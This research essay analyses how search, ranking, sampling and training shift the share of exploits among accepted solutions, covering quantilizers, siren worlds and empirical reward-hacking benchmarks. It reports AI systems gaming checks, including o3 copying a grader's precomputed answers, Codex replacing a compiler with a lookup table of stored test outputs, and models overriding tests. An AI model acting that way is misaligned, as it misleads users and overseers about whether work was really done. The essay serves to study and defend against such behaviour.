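The strongest case for abundance comes from neural networks, where the parameter settings that fit the training data are far too numerous to list. Goldstein's experiment showed that some of these settings fail on new data. Yet ordinary training tends to find ones that generalise.

The volume hypothesis holds that gradient descent finds settings that generalise well because, among the settings that fit the training data, these take up much more of the parameter space than those that generalise poorly. The natural test is to compare gradient descent with Guess and Check, which draws random settings until one fits the data. The chance that this first fit generalises well is the share of the fitting volume that such settings occupy. If gradient descent does no better than Guess and Check, volume is enough to explain its success.

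Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish stronger and weaker forms of the hypothesis. In the strongest form, the chance that training ends at a given setting depends only on how likely that setting was beforehand and how well it fits the data. They think this is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form more realistic, in which the hypothesis applies only between separate low-error regions, and the probability that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's size.

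To test the idea, they estimated the size of the neighbourhood in parameter space around a trained network where networks behave almost identically to it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, a random draw has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in that neighbourhood. Nobody could find such a network by Guess and Check, but the hypothesis is about relative sizes, and networks that generalised badly had smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised well.

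Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of this volume as the amount of information needed to describe the network's behaviour. On this reading, a behaviour that fills a millionth of the parameter space takes about 20 bits to describe, the same relation between weight and length as in the 2^−L rule. The most abundant behaviours can therefore also be the simplest if one counts parameter settings instead of functions.

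Volume alone can't fully explain which solutions a search finds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. It proves that for one class of these networks, Guess and Check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than a random setting chosen without looking at the data. Earlier results had shown that gradient descent does well in such cases, so it finds good solutions even though nearly all the volume of settings that fit the data generalises poorly. Adding layers has the opposite effect on Guess and Check, which in networks without nonlinear steps improves with depth until it generalises perfectly.

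Experiments had also seemed to conflict. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that a study against the hypothesis had used at most 32 training examples, while one in favour had used far more. They covered the range between these sizes with three small image classifiers whose parameters could take only two values. Guess and Check would have taken too long, so they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many parameter settings fit all the training data at each level of test accuracy. They took the most common level as the result random sampling would give.

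| Training examples (digit images, base network) | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Across all three networks and two sets of images, the gap was 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 examples and 5 to 14 with 600. For the deeper network on digits, however, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Wider networks generally did better under random sampling. This does not contradict the theorem about width, because the theorem does not cover the type of nonlinear step these classifiers use. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with two-valued parameters are a tool for measuring volume, not a model of large-scale training.

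They regard volume as a consequence of simplicity. Simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones, as in the one-megabyte example, so when the right answer is simple, the settings that generalise well fill a large volume. They add that volume is a poor basic explanation because whether a setting generalises well depends on data the network has not seen, while the tendency towards simple functions is a property of the network that exists before anyone chooses a task.

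That argument persuasively explains why the volume lies where it does, which the volume hypothesis leaves unexplained, but it does not account for the gap in the table. With 30 examples, a typical setting that fits the data is right on fewer than a third of new images, while gradient descent reaches untypical settings that are right on more than half. Something in the training procedure, and so in the search order, must cause the difference. The search order matters less as the data rule out more of the bad settings, much as Prophet's ranking mattered less for php, where exploits were scarcer.

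## Taking the first accepted solution or the highest-scoring one

A search that stops at the first solution to pass treats all accepted solutions as equally good. People often want the best one, so they collect many accepted candidates, score each on something like speed or a reviewer's rating, and keep the top scorer. Exploits can be rare among the accepted candidates yet common among the top scorers, in which case their share of all accepted candidates is a poor guide to whether the user ends up with one.

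### How a ranking changes the share

Suppose 1% of accepted candidates are exploits and the rest are intended solutions. Scores for both kinds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for intended solutions and 2 for exploits. Very high and very low scores are therefore more common among exploits.

Take a million candidates, of which 10,000 are exploits and 990,000 are intended solutions. About 15.9% of the exploits score above 2, or 1,587 of them, compared with 2.3% of the intended solutions, or 22,523. Exploits are therefore 6.6% of the candidates above 2. Only 228 exploits and 31 intended solutions score above 4, so exploits are 88% of that group. In general, for any cutoff t:

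odds of an exploit above t = (exploits ÷ intended solutions) × (fraction of exploits above t ÷ fraction of intended solutions above t)

The first factor is the overall ratio, which stays the same at every cutoff. The second depends only on how the scores of each kind vary. If the two kinds swap standard deviations, it shrinks as the cutoff rises, and the ranking removes exploits:

| Cutoff | Exploit share, exploit scores vary more | Exploit share, exploit scores vary less |
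|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Above 2 | 6.6% | 0.14% |
| Above 3 | 33% | 0.02% |
| Above 4 | 88% | 0.0014% |

Exploits can make up most of the highest-scoring candidates even when their average score is poor. If their mean were −1 instead of 0, with the larger standard deviation, they would still make up 66% of the candidates scoring above 4.

A user who takes the first candidate above a fixed cutoff gets an exploit as often as the table shows, however long the search runs. If the user instead draws n candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of an exploit depends on n, because a larger n raises the winning score. When exploit scores vary more, the winner is an exploit 1% of the time with one draw, about 10% with 100, about 42% with 1,000 and over 90% with 10,000. The earlier sampling formulas would give 1% for every n, because the draws are independent and the search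 weights never change.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the extremes matter most, because the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a large amount. If the error follows a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal weakens only very slowly as the measure rises, but if it follows a power law, which makes huge errors far more common, the correlation can turn negative.

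A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives conditions under which ranking by score works well. The theorem assumes that each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error. If large errors are rare enough (a bell curve qualifies) and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the candidates above a cutoff grows without limit as the cutoff rises. For example, if value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, a candidate that scores 4 has on average 2 points of value and 2 of error, which still makes it much better than the average candidate.

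This is compatible with the 88% above because the theorem assumes that the error has the same distribution for every candidate, whereas in the two-spread example one kind of candidate has more variable scores than the other. Value also has an upper limit when it depends only on whether a program does what its author wanted.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases in which optimisation moves into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. According to the paper, weak optimisation may not reveal the problem. Someone who inspected 100 random candidates from the example would expect to find one exploit and have no reason to suspect the 88%.

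### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong made an early form of this argument in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a 2014 forum post. Armstrong imagines a malicious AI that designs possible future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, who choose one to bring about. The AI has to carry out the chosen plan honestly, so it can do harm only through the design. It would produce a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering from them.

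If siren worlds are possible, an exhaustive search through all possible worlds will find them, even if no one designed them. Armstrong allows that good worlds may far outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world has to contain both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Choosing the world that does best under inspection might therefore seem fairly safe.

Armstrong argues that "marketing worlds" will fill the top of the ranking. Unlike siren worlds, these need not hide anything evil. Everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, and a world that devotes all its resources to seeming good will usually outscore one that devotes them to being good. Adding more checks doesn't help, because the search then favours worlds that pass both the old checks and the new ones. Armstrong therefore suggests choosing at random among all the worlds that inspectors would find acceptable. Siren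 and marketing worlds are rare in that larger group, so a random choice would probably be fine even though the top-ranked one would not.

One commenter objected that this does not follow. Let B be the inspectors' criterion and A be what people really want. Armstrong had given reasons to think that the world with the highest B is not the world with the highest A, but the highest-B world could still be better on A than a random acceptable world. If A and B are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, maximising B gives the same A on average as a random choice. Since people designed B to approximate A, the commenter argued, the top-ranked world should have a higher A on average than a random one.

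Armstrong replied that A and B compete for resources. If A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter suggested that seeming good and being good are correlated among ordinary worlds but may not be among worlds that all seem excellent. Near the top, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting an inspector's bias stays about as hard. The objector answered that giving up some bananas yields apples only if someone uses the freed resources to grow them, and that a random world with fewer bananas may have less of everything.

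The objector was right that a high score on B does not by itself imply a low A. The two-spread example also needs a further assumption, because the ranking raises the share of exploits only if their scores vary more than those of intended solutions. The replies give plausible reasons why they might, such as that fooling an inspector is easier than improving a world that is already excellent. But those reasons depend on the inspectors and the worlds, and nobody in the exchange had data on either.

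Armstrong also made a narrower argument that does not depend on A and B being opposed. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^102 random worlds would find about 100 acceptable ones and have only about a 1 in 10^18 chance of including a siren or marketing world. A search through 10^121 would almost certainly include several, and one of them would score highest. The best search is therefore large enough to find an acceptable world but too small to be likely to include a siren or marketing world.

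Another commenter proposed taking the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. With the same numbers, the first world to pass inspection is a siren or marketing world about once in 10^20 searches. That probability does not grow with the number of worlds available, because the search stops at the first acceptable world rather than ranking them all. The drawback is that the user cannot choose the best of the acceptable worlds.

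Armstrong's other suggestion was to limit the choice to realistic worlds. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future lead to 2^25 (about 33 million) worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. This fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors. The objector later noticed that realism also helps because worlds that people might plausibly bring about already reflect human preferences, so a random draw from them is safer than a random draw from all possible worlds.

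### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this kind of restraint as the quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks from that fraction at random according to the original weights. With f = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as f shrinks towards zero it behaves increasingly like a maximiser.

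Discarding all actions outside the top fraction f multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/f. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/f times that of the trusted distribution, which is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, because it allows for the worst case, in which all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

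If the harm is the chance of returning an exploit, the limit is well above the actual harm in the two-spread example. Exploits there make up 1% of the trusted distribution, and their scores vary more than those of the other solutions. They make up 2.6% of the top tenth, where the limit is 10%, and about 12% of the top hundredth, where the limit is 100% and so guarantees nothing. In the top thousandth, about half are exploits.

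GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the idea, lists a question about why quantilizers do not also cut off the upper end of the distribution. This would help in the example, where 4.2% of candidates scoring between 2 and 3 are exploits, compared with 6.6% of all candidates scoring above 2. But if the scores of exploits varied less than those of intended solutions, the same rule would discard the safest candidates. The rule therefore requires knowledge of the scores that the quantilizer's guarantee does not.

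Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, derived a guarantee that depends directly on the share among the top scorers. Their agent moves between states and observes a reward in each, but in up to q "corrupt" states the observed reward may be false. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If N states reach that cutoff, the average true reward is at least

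δ × (1 − q/N).

At most q/N of the high scorers are corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that high-reward states are plentiful. For example, at least a tenth of all states have a reward of 0.9 or above. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best cutoff is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states reach it, so at most about 3.2% of the high scorers are corrupt. The agent then loses no more than about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same conditions, an agent that always seeks the highest observed reward can lose nearly all the reward.

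They note that randomising helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would choose, and that it would gain nothing if those states were scattered at random.

Their simulations used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one or more uncorrupted tiles worth 0.9. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and earned a true reward of about 0.01 with one uncorrupted tile and 0.03 with two. The best quantilising agents earned 0.38 and 0.62 in the same settings. Their results varied widely between runs, as expected for agents that pick a tile at random and stay on it. The theory recommends a cutoff of 0.8 for a grid of that size, which did worst of the three tested, but this recommendation assumes plentiful high-reward states, and the grid had very few.

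### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* compares the distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is probably safe even if nobody has inspected each apple. But somebody still has to find a heap with few rotten apples and estimate how many there are. *Embedded Agency* also points out that shrinking f appears to improve performance while the risk grows, and that the eventual failure may be sudden.

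Repeated decisions weaken the limit, as Taylor acknowledged. If a quantilizer picks from the top tenth in each of six decisions, any particular sequence of six actions can be up to 10^6 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If the harm comes from a combination of actions that are each harmless alone, the limit is a factor of a million instead of ten.

The score also must not greatly understate how good some actions are. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 10 units of harm, the other half do 10 units of good, and the score ignores both. The average harm is zero, so the distribution looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer that keeps the top half does 10 units of harm every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only pure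 imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If the score can overstate value only up to some limit but understate it without limit, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores, including a pinball game in which the player can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true results than those agents. But compared with plain imitation of human play, quantilizing clearly helped only in the hopping robot task and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, one of the tasks where quantilizing did worse than imitation. Even there, the guarantee did not strictly cover the learned quantilizers,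 because they only approximated the ideal ones.

A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, noted that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. For a language model that writes programs, a simple approximation is to draw many programs, rank them, and choose one at random from the top tenth. Keeping the best of N draws also limits how much selection can favour any one program, making it at most N times as likely as in a single draw.

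### Verified programs with a second goal

A proof checker only accepts or rejects a program, so all verified programs tie. If the user takes the first one, the search weights determine the risk of an exploit. Asking for the shortest or fastest verified program breaks the tie, but this criterion can favour exploits even though the specification has not changed.

For the order-only sort, the program that returns an empty list takes almost no time, while a real sorting routine has to read the whole input. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's accepted programs returns the empty list and the rest are real sorting routines. The first accepted program then has a 0.1% chance of being the exploit. If the user collects 1,000 accepted programs and keeps the fastest, the chance of keeping an exploit rises to 63%, because one copy among the 1,000 is enough to be the fastest.

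Choosing the shortest solution can have the same effect. In the AND example, the shortest expression that passes the three tests is the single leaf 0, so this rule selects the exploit even when the proposer rarely writes a 0. With a large enough test suite, though, the rule favours a real sorting routine over a table of stored answers. Ranking programs by how many extra tests they pass should also favour intended solutions, provided the extra tests cover what the original ones missed.

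A user who wants speed could choose at random from the fastest tenth of the accepted programs. If 0.1% of accepted programs are exploits, at most 1% of the programs in that tenth are exploits. This limit depends on exploits' share of accepted programs, which can be far higher than their share of all proposals.

Random choice is less useful when many candidates share one flaw. Everitt and colleagues describe a corrupt state that an agent can reach by many routes. Choosing at random among the highest-scoring routes doesn't help, because nearly all of them lead to that state. They therefore have the agent choose among plans that earn their reward in different states. Programs can likewise be grouped by behavior, with samples drawn from the groups. This prevents 500 padded copies of the empty-list program from crowding out the real routines, but it can also raise the share of exploits if the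 exploits behave differently from one another and the intended programs do not.

The user could instead set a time limit and take the first verified program that meets it. If ordinary sorting routines can meet the limit, the share of exploits stays close to what it was without the limit, and the user gives up only the extra speed of the fastest programs. If the limit is too tight for any real sorting routine, every program that meets it is an exploit.

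## Which kinds of added strength change the share

Replacing a language model with a better one does not change which programs pass a test suite, but it changes how often the search proposes each of them. The third step of the four-step argument therefore still holds, but the conclusion can fail when these search weights shift. Extra independent attempts do not change the weights, but a more capable proposer, a search that builds on its earlier attempts, and training on the checker's results all can.

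Let u again be the probability that an attempt yields an exploit, and i the probability that it yields an intended solution. The table shows two hypothetical upgrades.

| Task | i, before and after | u, before and after | Exploit share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, easy exploit | 0.001 → 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 91% → 17% |
| Moderate task, hidden exploit | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.00001 → 0.05 | 0.01% → 14% |

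The share rises when u grows by a larger factor than i, and falls when u grows by a smaller one. On the hard task, the old model rarely produced an intended solution but found an exploit by chance fairly often. The new model produces twice as many exploits per attempt but a hundred times as many intended solutions, so the share falls. On the moderate task, the old model almost never found the exploit, because finding it takes skill. The upgrade triples the rate of intended solutions and multiplies the rate of exploits by 5,000, so the share rises. Neither upgrade changes the satisfying set, so counting its members could not have predicted these changes.

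Exploits per attempt rise in both cases, which matters to anyone who puts every accepted program into use.

### More capable models

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task had a written description, a suite of visible tests that the agent could run while it worked, and a hidden suite. The visible tests check one feature at a time, such as joining two database tables or grouping rows. The hidden tests combine features but require nothing beyond the description. The paper measures the gap between the two pass rates.

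Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests, though no model's gap reached zero. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points. Length predicted the gap only weakly (R² was 0.21), but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

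The gap between visible and hidden test scores does not measure the share of programs that are exploits. Suppose ten programs pass all the visible tests. If each fails a tenth of the hidden tests, the gap is 10 points and all ten are exploits, since none does everything the author wanted. If nine pass every hidden test and one fails them all, the gap is still 10 points, but the exploit share is 10%. Unfinished programs can also have a gap. One genuine attempt at a C compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, although any checker that required a full pass would have rejected it.

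Much of the gap also came from honest mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that its code for joining tables had added. A more skilled programmer would probably have avoided this mistake, so it is unsurprising that this kind of exploit becomes rarer as models improve.

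Shortcuts that an agent has to discover and decide to use may behave differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching server logs and speeding up code. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract certain records from a large log, but it noticed the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. This took two tool calls, whereas extracting the records takes about eight. Thaman's software searched the record of each run for this and five other types of exploit.

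| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same proportion of tasks, yet o3 used an exploit in about one run in eight and Opus in none, so ability at the task can't explain the difference. These rates aren't shares either, because a run can use an exploit and still produce the right answer, as o3 did with the log, and because the denominator includes runs that failed.

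The harder versions left the same exploits open but took more work to solve honestly. The median successful honest run used 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, as one would expect if i fell while u stayed about the same. The increases for models that started near zero are too small to be individually significant.

Anthropic tests its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. Every pass is therefore an exploit, so the share is always 100% and the results measure only how often a model uses one. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model hacked 37.5% of the impossible problems and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0%. With an instruction not to hack, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. All Things How, a how-to website, gives 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction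 and 12.5% with it. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that u need not rise with capability and that an instruction can change it by more than a new model does. They don't isolate the effect of capability, because developers can also train newer models to avoid exploits.

### Longer search on one task

Coding agents usually revise their programs many times, so each attempt depends on the previous ones. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising the revisions. AIDE builds a tree of versions and extends whichever scores best on the visible tests. The other two methods revise a single version repeatedly, but one returns the last version while the other keeps the best so far.

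More steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the run under the first two methods and stayed flatter under the third, while the worst gaps often widened. No method was consistently better. Keeping the best version gave the agent Codex its largest gap but did relatively well with another agent, OpenCode. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three methods.

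Zhao and colleagues suggest that later revisions often add a fix for one feature without improving the design common to all the features. This makes the share hard to predict from the number of steps. Further revision makes the intended solution more likely if the agent can still find general improvements. Once it has run out of them, the only edits that raise the visible score may be ones that fit the tests.

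In an extreme case, on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests. It later compiled the test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it for its higher score. If the run had ended before Codex built the table, AIDE would have returned the genuine compiler.

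A model can also search for longer before giving a single answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which a model must find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes. Helff and colleagues detected such lists by renaming the trains and checking the answer again, since only a real rule still works with the new names.

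With GPT-5-mini, the number of these shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The share evidently rose between low and medium effort, because it started at zero. Between medium and high, it rose only if the number of genuine rules grew by less than a factor of about 2.6, and the shortcut counts alone aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

Thaman instead varied the length of the job, linking up to seven tasks so that each used the results of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, much more common at five, and about level after that. Longer chains give an agent more chances to exploit, but if the risk per step were constant, exploits would rise steadily rather than jump at five.

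Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first graded on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. This is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65, so the exact position of the jump deserves little weight.

### Training on the check

In one idealised form of training, the share stays exactly where it was. Suppose training rewards a model for accepted answers and penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the best policy under these two pressures. For a given prompt, it gives each answer y the probability

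new probability of y = (old probability of y) × e^(r/β) ÷ Z,

where r is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every accepted answer gets the same multiplier. Training therefore acts as a filter that shifts probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the proportions among the accepted ones.

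For example, suppose a model produces exploits 1% of the time, intended solutions 9% of the time and failures 90% of the time. If e^(1/β) is 100, the trained model produces exploits 9.2% of the time and intended solutions 82.6% of the time. Exploits become about nine times as frequent per attempt, but their share of accepted answers stays at 10%. Training here preserves the ratio of exploits to intended solutions in the original model's output, which may be very different from the ratio among all possible solutions that satisfy the specification.

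Pooling prompts can still change the share, as it did with extra attempts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a pure filter would have raised the share pooled over all prompts by 5.7 percentage points.

Actual training differs from the filter because all prompts share one set of parameters. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network that multiplies single digits and a checker that accepts one particular wrong answer to each of 64 problems. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. If the checker accepts "23" for one problem, training makes "23" more likely on that problem and, through the shared parameters, on others too. Training on each problem where the checker rejects "23" has the opposite effect.

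Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training lowered this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with a wide spread between runs. With training steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 points on average when the wrong answer worked on every problem, but still fell when each worked on only one. The difference between the two cases almost vanished when each problem had its own copy of the network, which is good evidence that the shared parameters caused it. The result depends on the training settings, though, since even larger steps also made wrong answers that worked on only one problem more common.

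Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why two earlier studies of language models disagree. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained three small models on Python tasks with weak tests. The models produced the same wrong outputs before training, and false positives were at their long-run share from the first steps. Over 400 steps, the share stayed flat for two models and declined for the third. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

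The weak Python tests accept different mistakes on different tasks, whereas a model in the Countdown-Code environment can override the test, which works on every task. That fits the pattern in the multiplication experiment, but nobody has measured the relevant quantity in either study. Model size could also matter. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a hack rate of 8%, while models with 7 to 8 billion reached 45% to 50%. The leaky-test study used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so its flat result may not extend to larger models.

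Helff and colleagues give cleaner evidence that a weak checker can cause exploitation. They trained two identical models the same way, except that one was rewarded using the original puzzle checker and the other using the stricter check with renamed trains. The gap between results on the two checks widened during training for the first model and stayed near zero for the second.

Training can also make intended solutions rarer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell. A pure filter would have made correct answers more likely too, provided the checker accepted all of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar decline in a model trained to satisfy medical grading criteria. With a weak grader, the model's score on an independent benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its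 improvement by step 450, while with a strong grader it was still improving at the end. The paper also tracks the fraction of newly credited criteria that the model had not really met. This isolates the effect of training better than a share that includes credit the model would have earned anyway.

The two DeepSeek models in Thaman's benchmark share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 then went through mostly supervised training and R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero solved 81.2% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for V3, but its exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6%. Its exploit rate was higher in all four families of tasks. Exploits were about 23 times as common in R1-Zero, while successes were about 4% more common, so this looks like the second invented upgrade. However, the comparison is observational. The models differ in everything that followed their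 initial training, and neither trained on this benchmark's own checks.

### Training compared with sampling

Training isn't bound by the factor of N that limits best-of-N sampling, but it can't reward an exploit until the model has sampled it. Training can then make the model use the exploit regularly. An agent with a memory can also keep using an exploit without any change to its parameters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, for example, models repeated a cheat in later games.

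Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared training with sampling under equal budgets. They took 32 real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and rewarded a model for plans that scored well under the remaining rules in a simulation. They then counted how many of those loopholes the model rediscovered. They also built 20 realistic regulations with planted loopholes and rewrote them as the laws of fictional worlds.

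| Known loopholes found | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N | Repeated prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 61.3% | 53.8% | 42.8% |
| Realistic, planted loopholes | 52.0% | 44.2% | 46.5% |
| Fictional, planted loopholes | 52.1% | 60.6% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning found more loopholes than best-of-N on the real regulations and the realistic planted ones, but fewer on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues note that the planted sets concentrate on a few loopholes, so there is little left to find after those.

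Reinforcement learning differed from best-of-N in both feedback and parameter updates. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole during reinforcement learning, the researchers added a rule that closed it and showed the model the new rule. In best-of-N, the model produced all its samples in one pass, without seeing these rules. In repeated prompting, the model saw such rules as they accumulated, but its parameters stayed fixed. Repeated prompting found fewer loopholes than reinforcement learning on all three sets, which suggests that the parameter updates helped and that feedback alone does not explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

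These results are about the number of distinct exploits found. On the real regulations, 91% of the strategies that Liu and colleagues collected with reinforcement learning matched a known loophole, compared with 84% of those collected with best-of-N. These percentages aren't exploit shares, because nobody counted the legitimate plans that also scored well. In one social-media example, reinforcement learning reached 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against treating this as a general multiplier for reinforcement learning.

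Wahi also constructs an example in which the better method depends on which outputs the score overrates. A model has five possible outputs, with an average true value of 0.31. If the score overrates two rare outputs, choosing the best of n raises the true value to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. An idealised form of training peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40. A third method, which stands in for changing the prompt, can shift the probabilities only to a limited extent. It ends at 0.60 because it can't make the rare outputs common. But if the score overrates the most common output, which is worthless, all three methods lower the true value, and the limited one ends at 0.04.

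### Why the measurements point in different directions

Zhao and colleagues mostly measured mistakes that a better programmer would not make, while Thaman measured shortcuts that an agent has to notice and choose to use. Greater skill should raise i in both settings. It also lowers u when the failures are mistakes, but it may raise u when they are shortcuts, by helping the agent notice more of them. Whether the agent uses the shortcuts it notices depends heavily on its training and instructions, as the contrast between o3 and Opus 4.5 suggests.

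The studies also use different denominators, and some use none. SpecBench subtracts one pass rate from another, the Reward Hacking Benchmark divides by all runs, Helff and colleagues report counts of shortcuts, and Liu and colleagues divide by the number of known loopholes. On the hard task in the opening table, a researcher who counted exploits per attempt would correctly report that the new model was twice as bad, while one who measured the share would correctly report a large improvement.

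In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer a general effect of scale from differences in exploit rates between models. Such comparisons don't separate a model's scale from its training, prompts, architecture or mix of tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban also argue that stronger optimisation may either expose a flaw in a measure or improve the thing being measured, so researchers have to estimate the direction of the effect in each setting. The evidence here supports that caution. A useful estimate would report u and i separately for the same tasks before and after a change. Ulurmak and Kurban also want studies to test whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

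### Closing exploits without weakening the search

Thaman closed loopholes by randomising intermediate results, checking each step, protecting the grader's files and limiting what the agents could read. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the proportion of tasks solved only fell from 83.2% to 82.8%. If the agents that used the blocked exploits had no other way to succeed, the proportion solved could have fallen by as much as 5.7 points. So most of the agents that lost a shortcut must have either solved the task honestly or been failing it anyway. For example, once o3 could not reach the precomputed answers, it extracted the log records properly. Closing loopholes this way can remove exploits while leaving the intended solutions in place, although the software that detects exploits could miss new kinds.

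Loopholes that work on many problems may be the ones to close first. The checker for Li and colleagues' multiplication network accepted one particular wrong answer on every problem and other wrong answers on only one problem each. They compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of the checker's errors, so counting errors alone would not have distinguished them. After training, accuracy was 98.7% when the repair had removed the answer that worked on every problem and 90.9% when it had removed the others. With larger training steps, the difference grew to 38 points.

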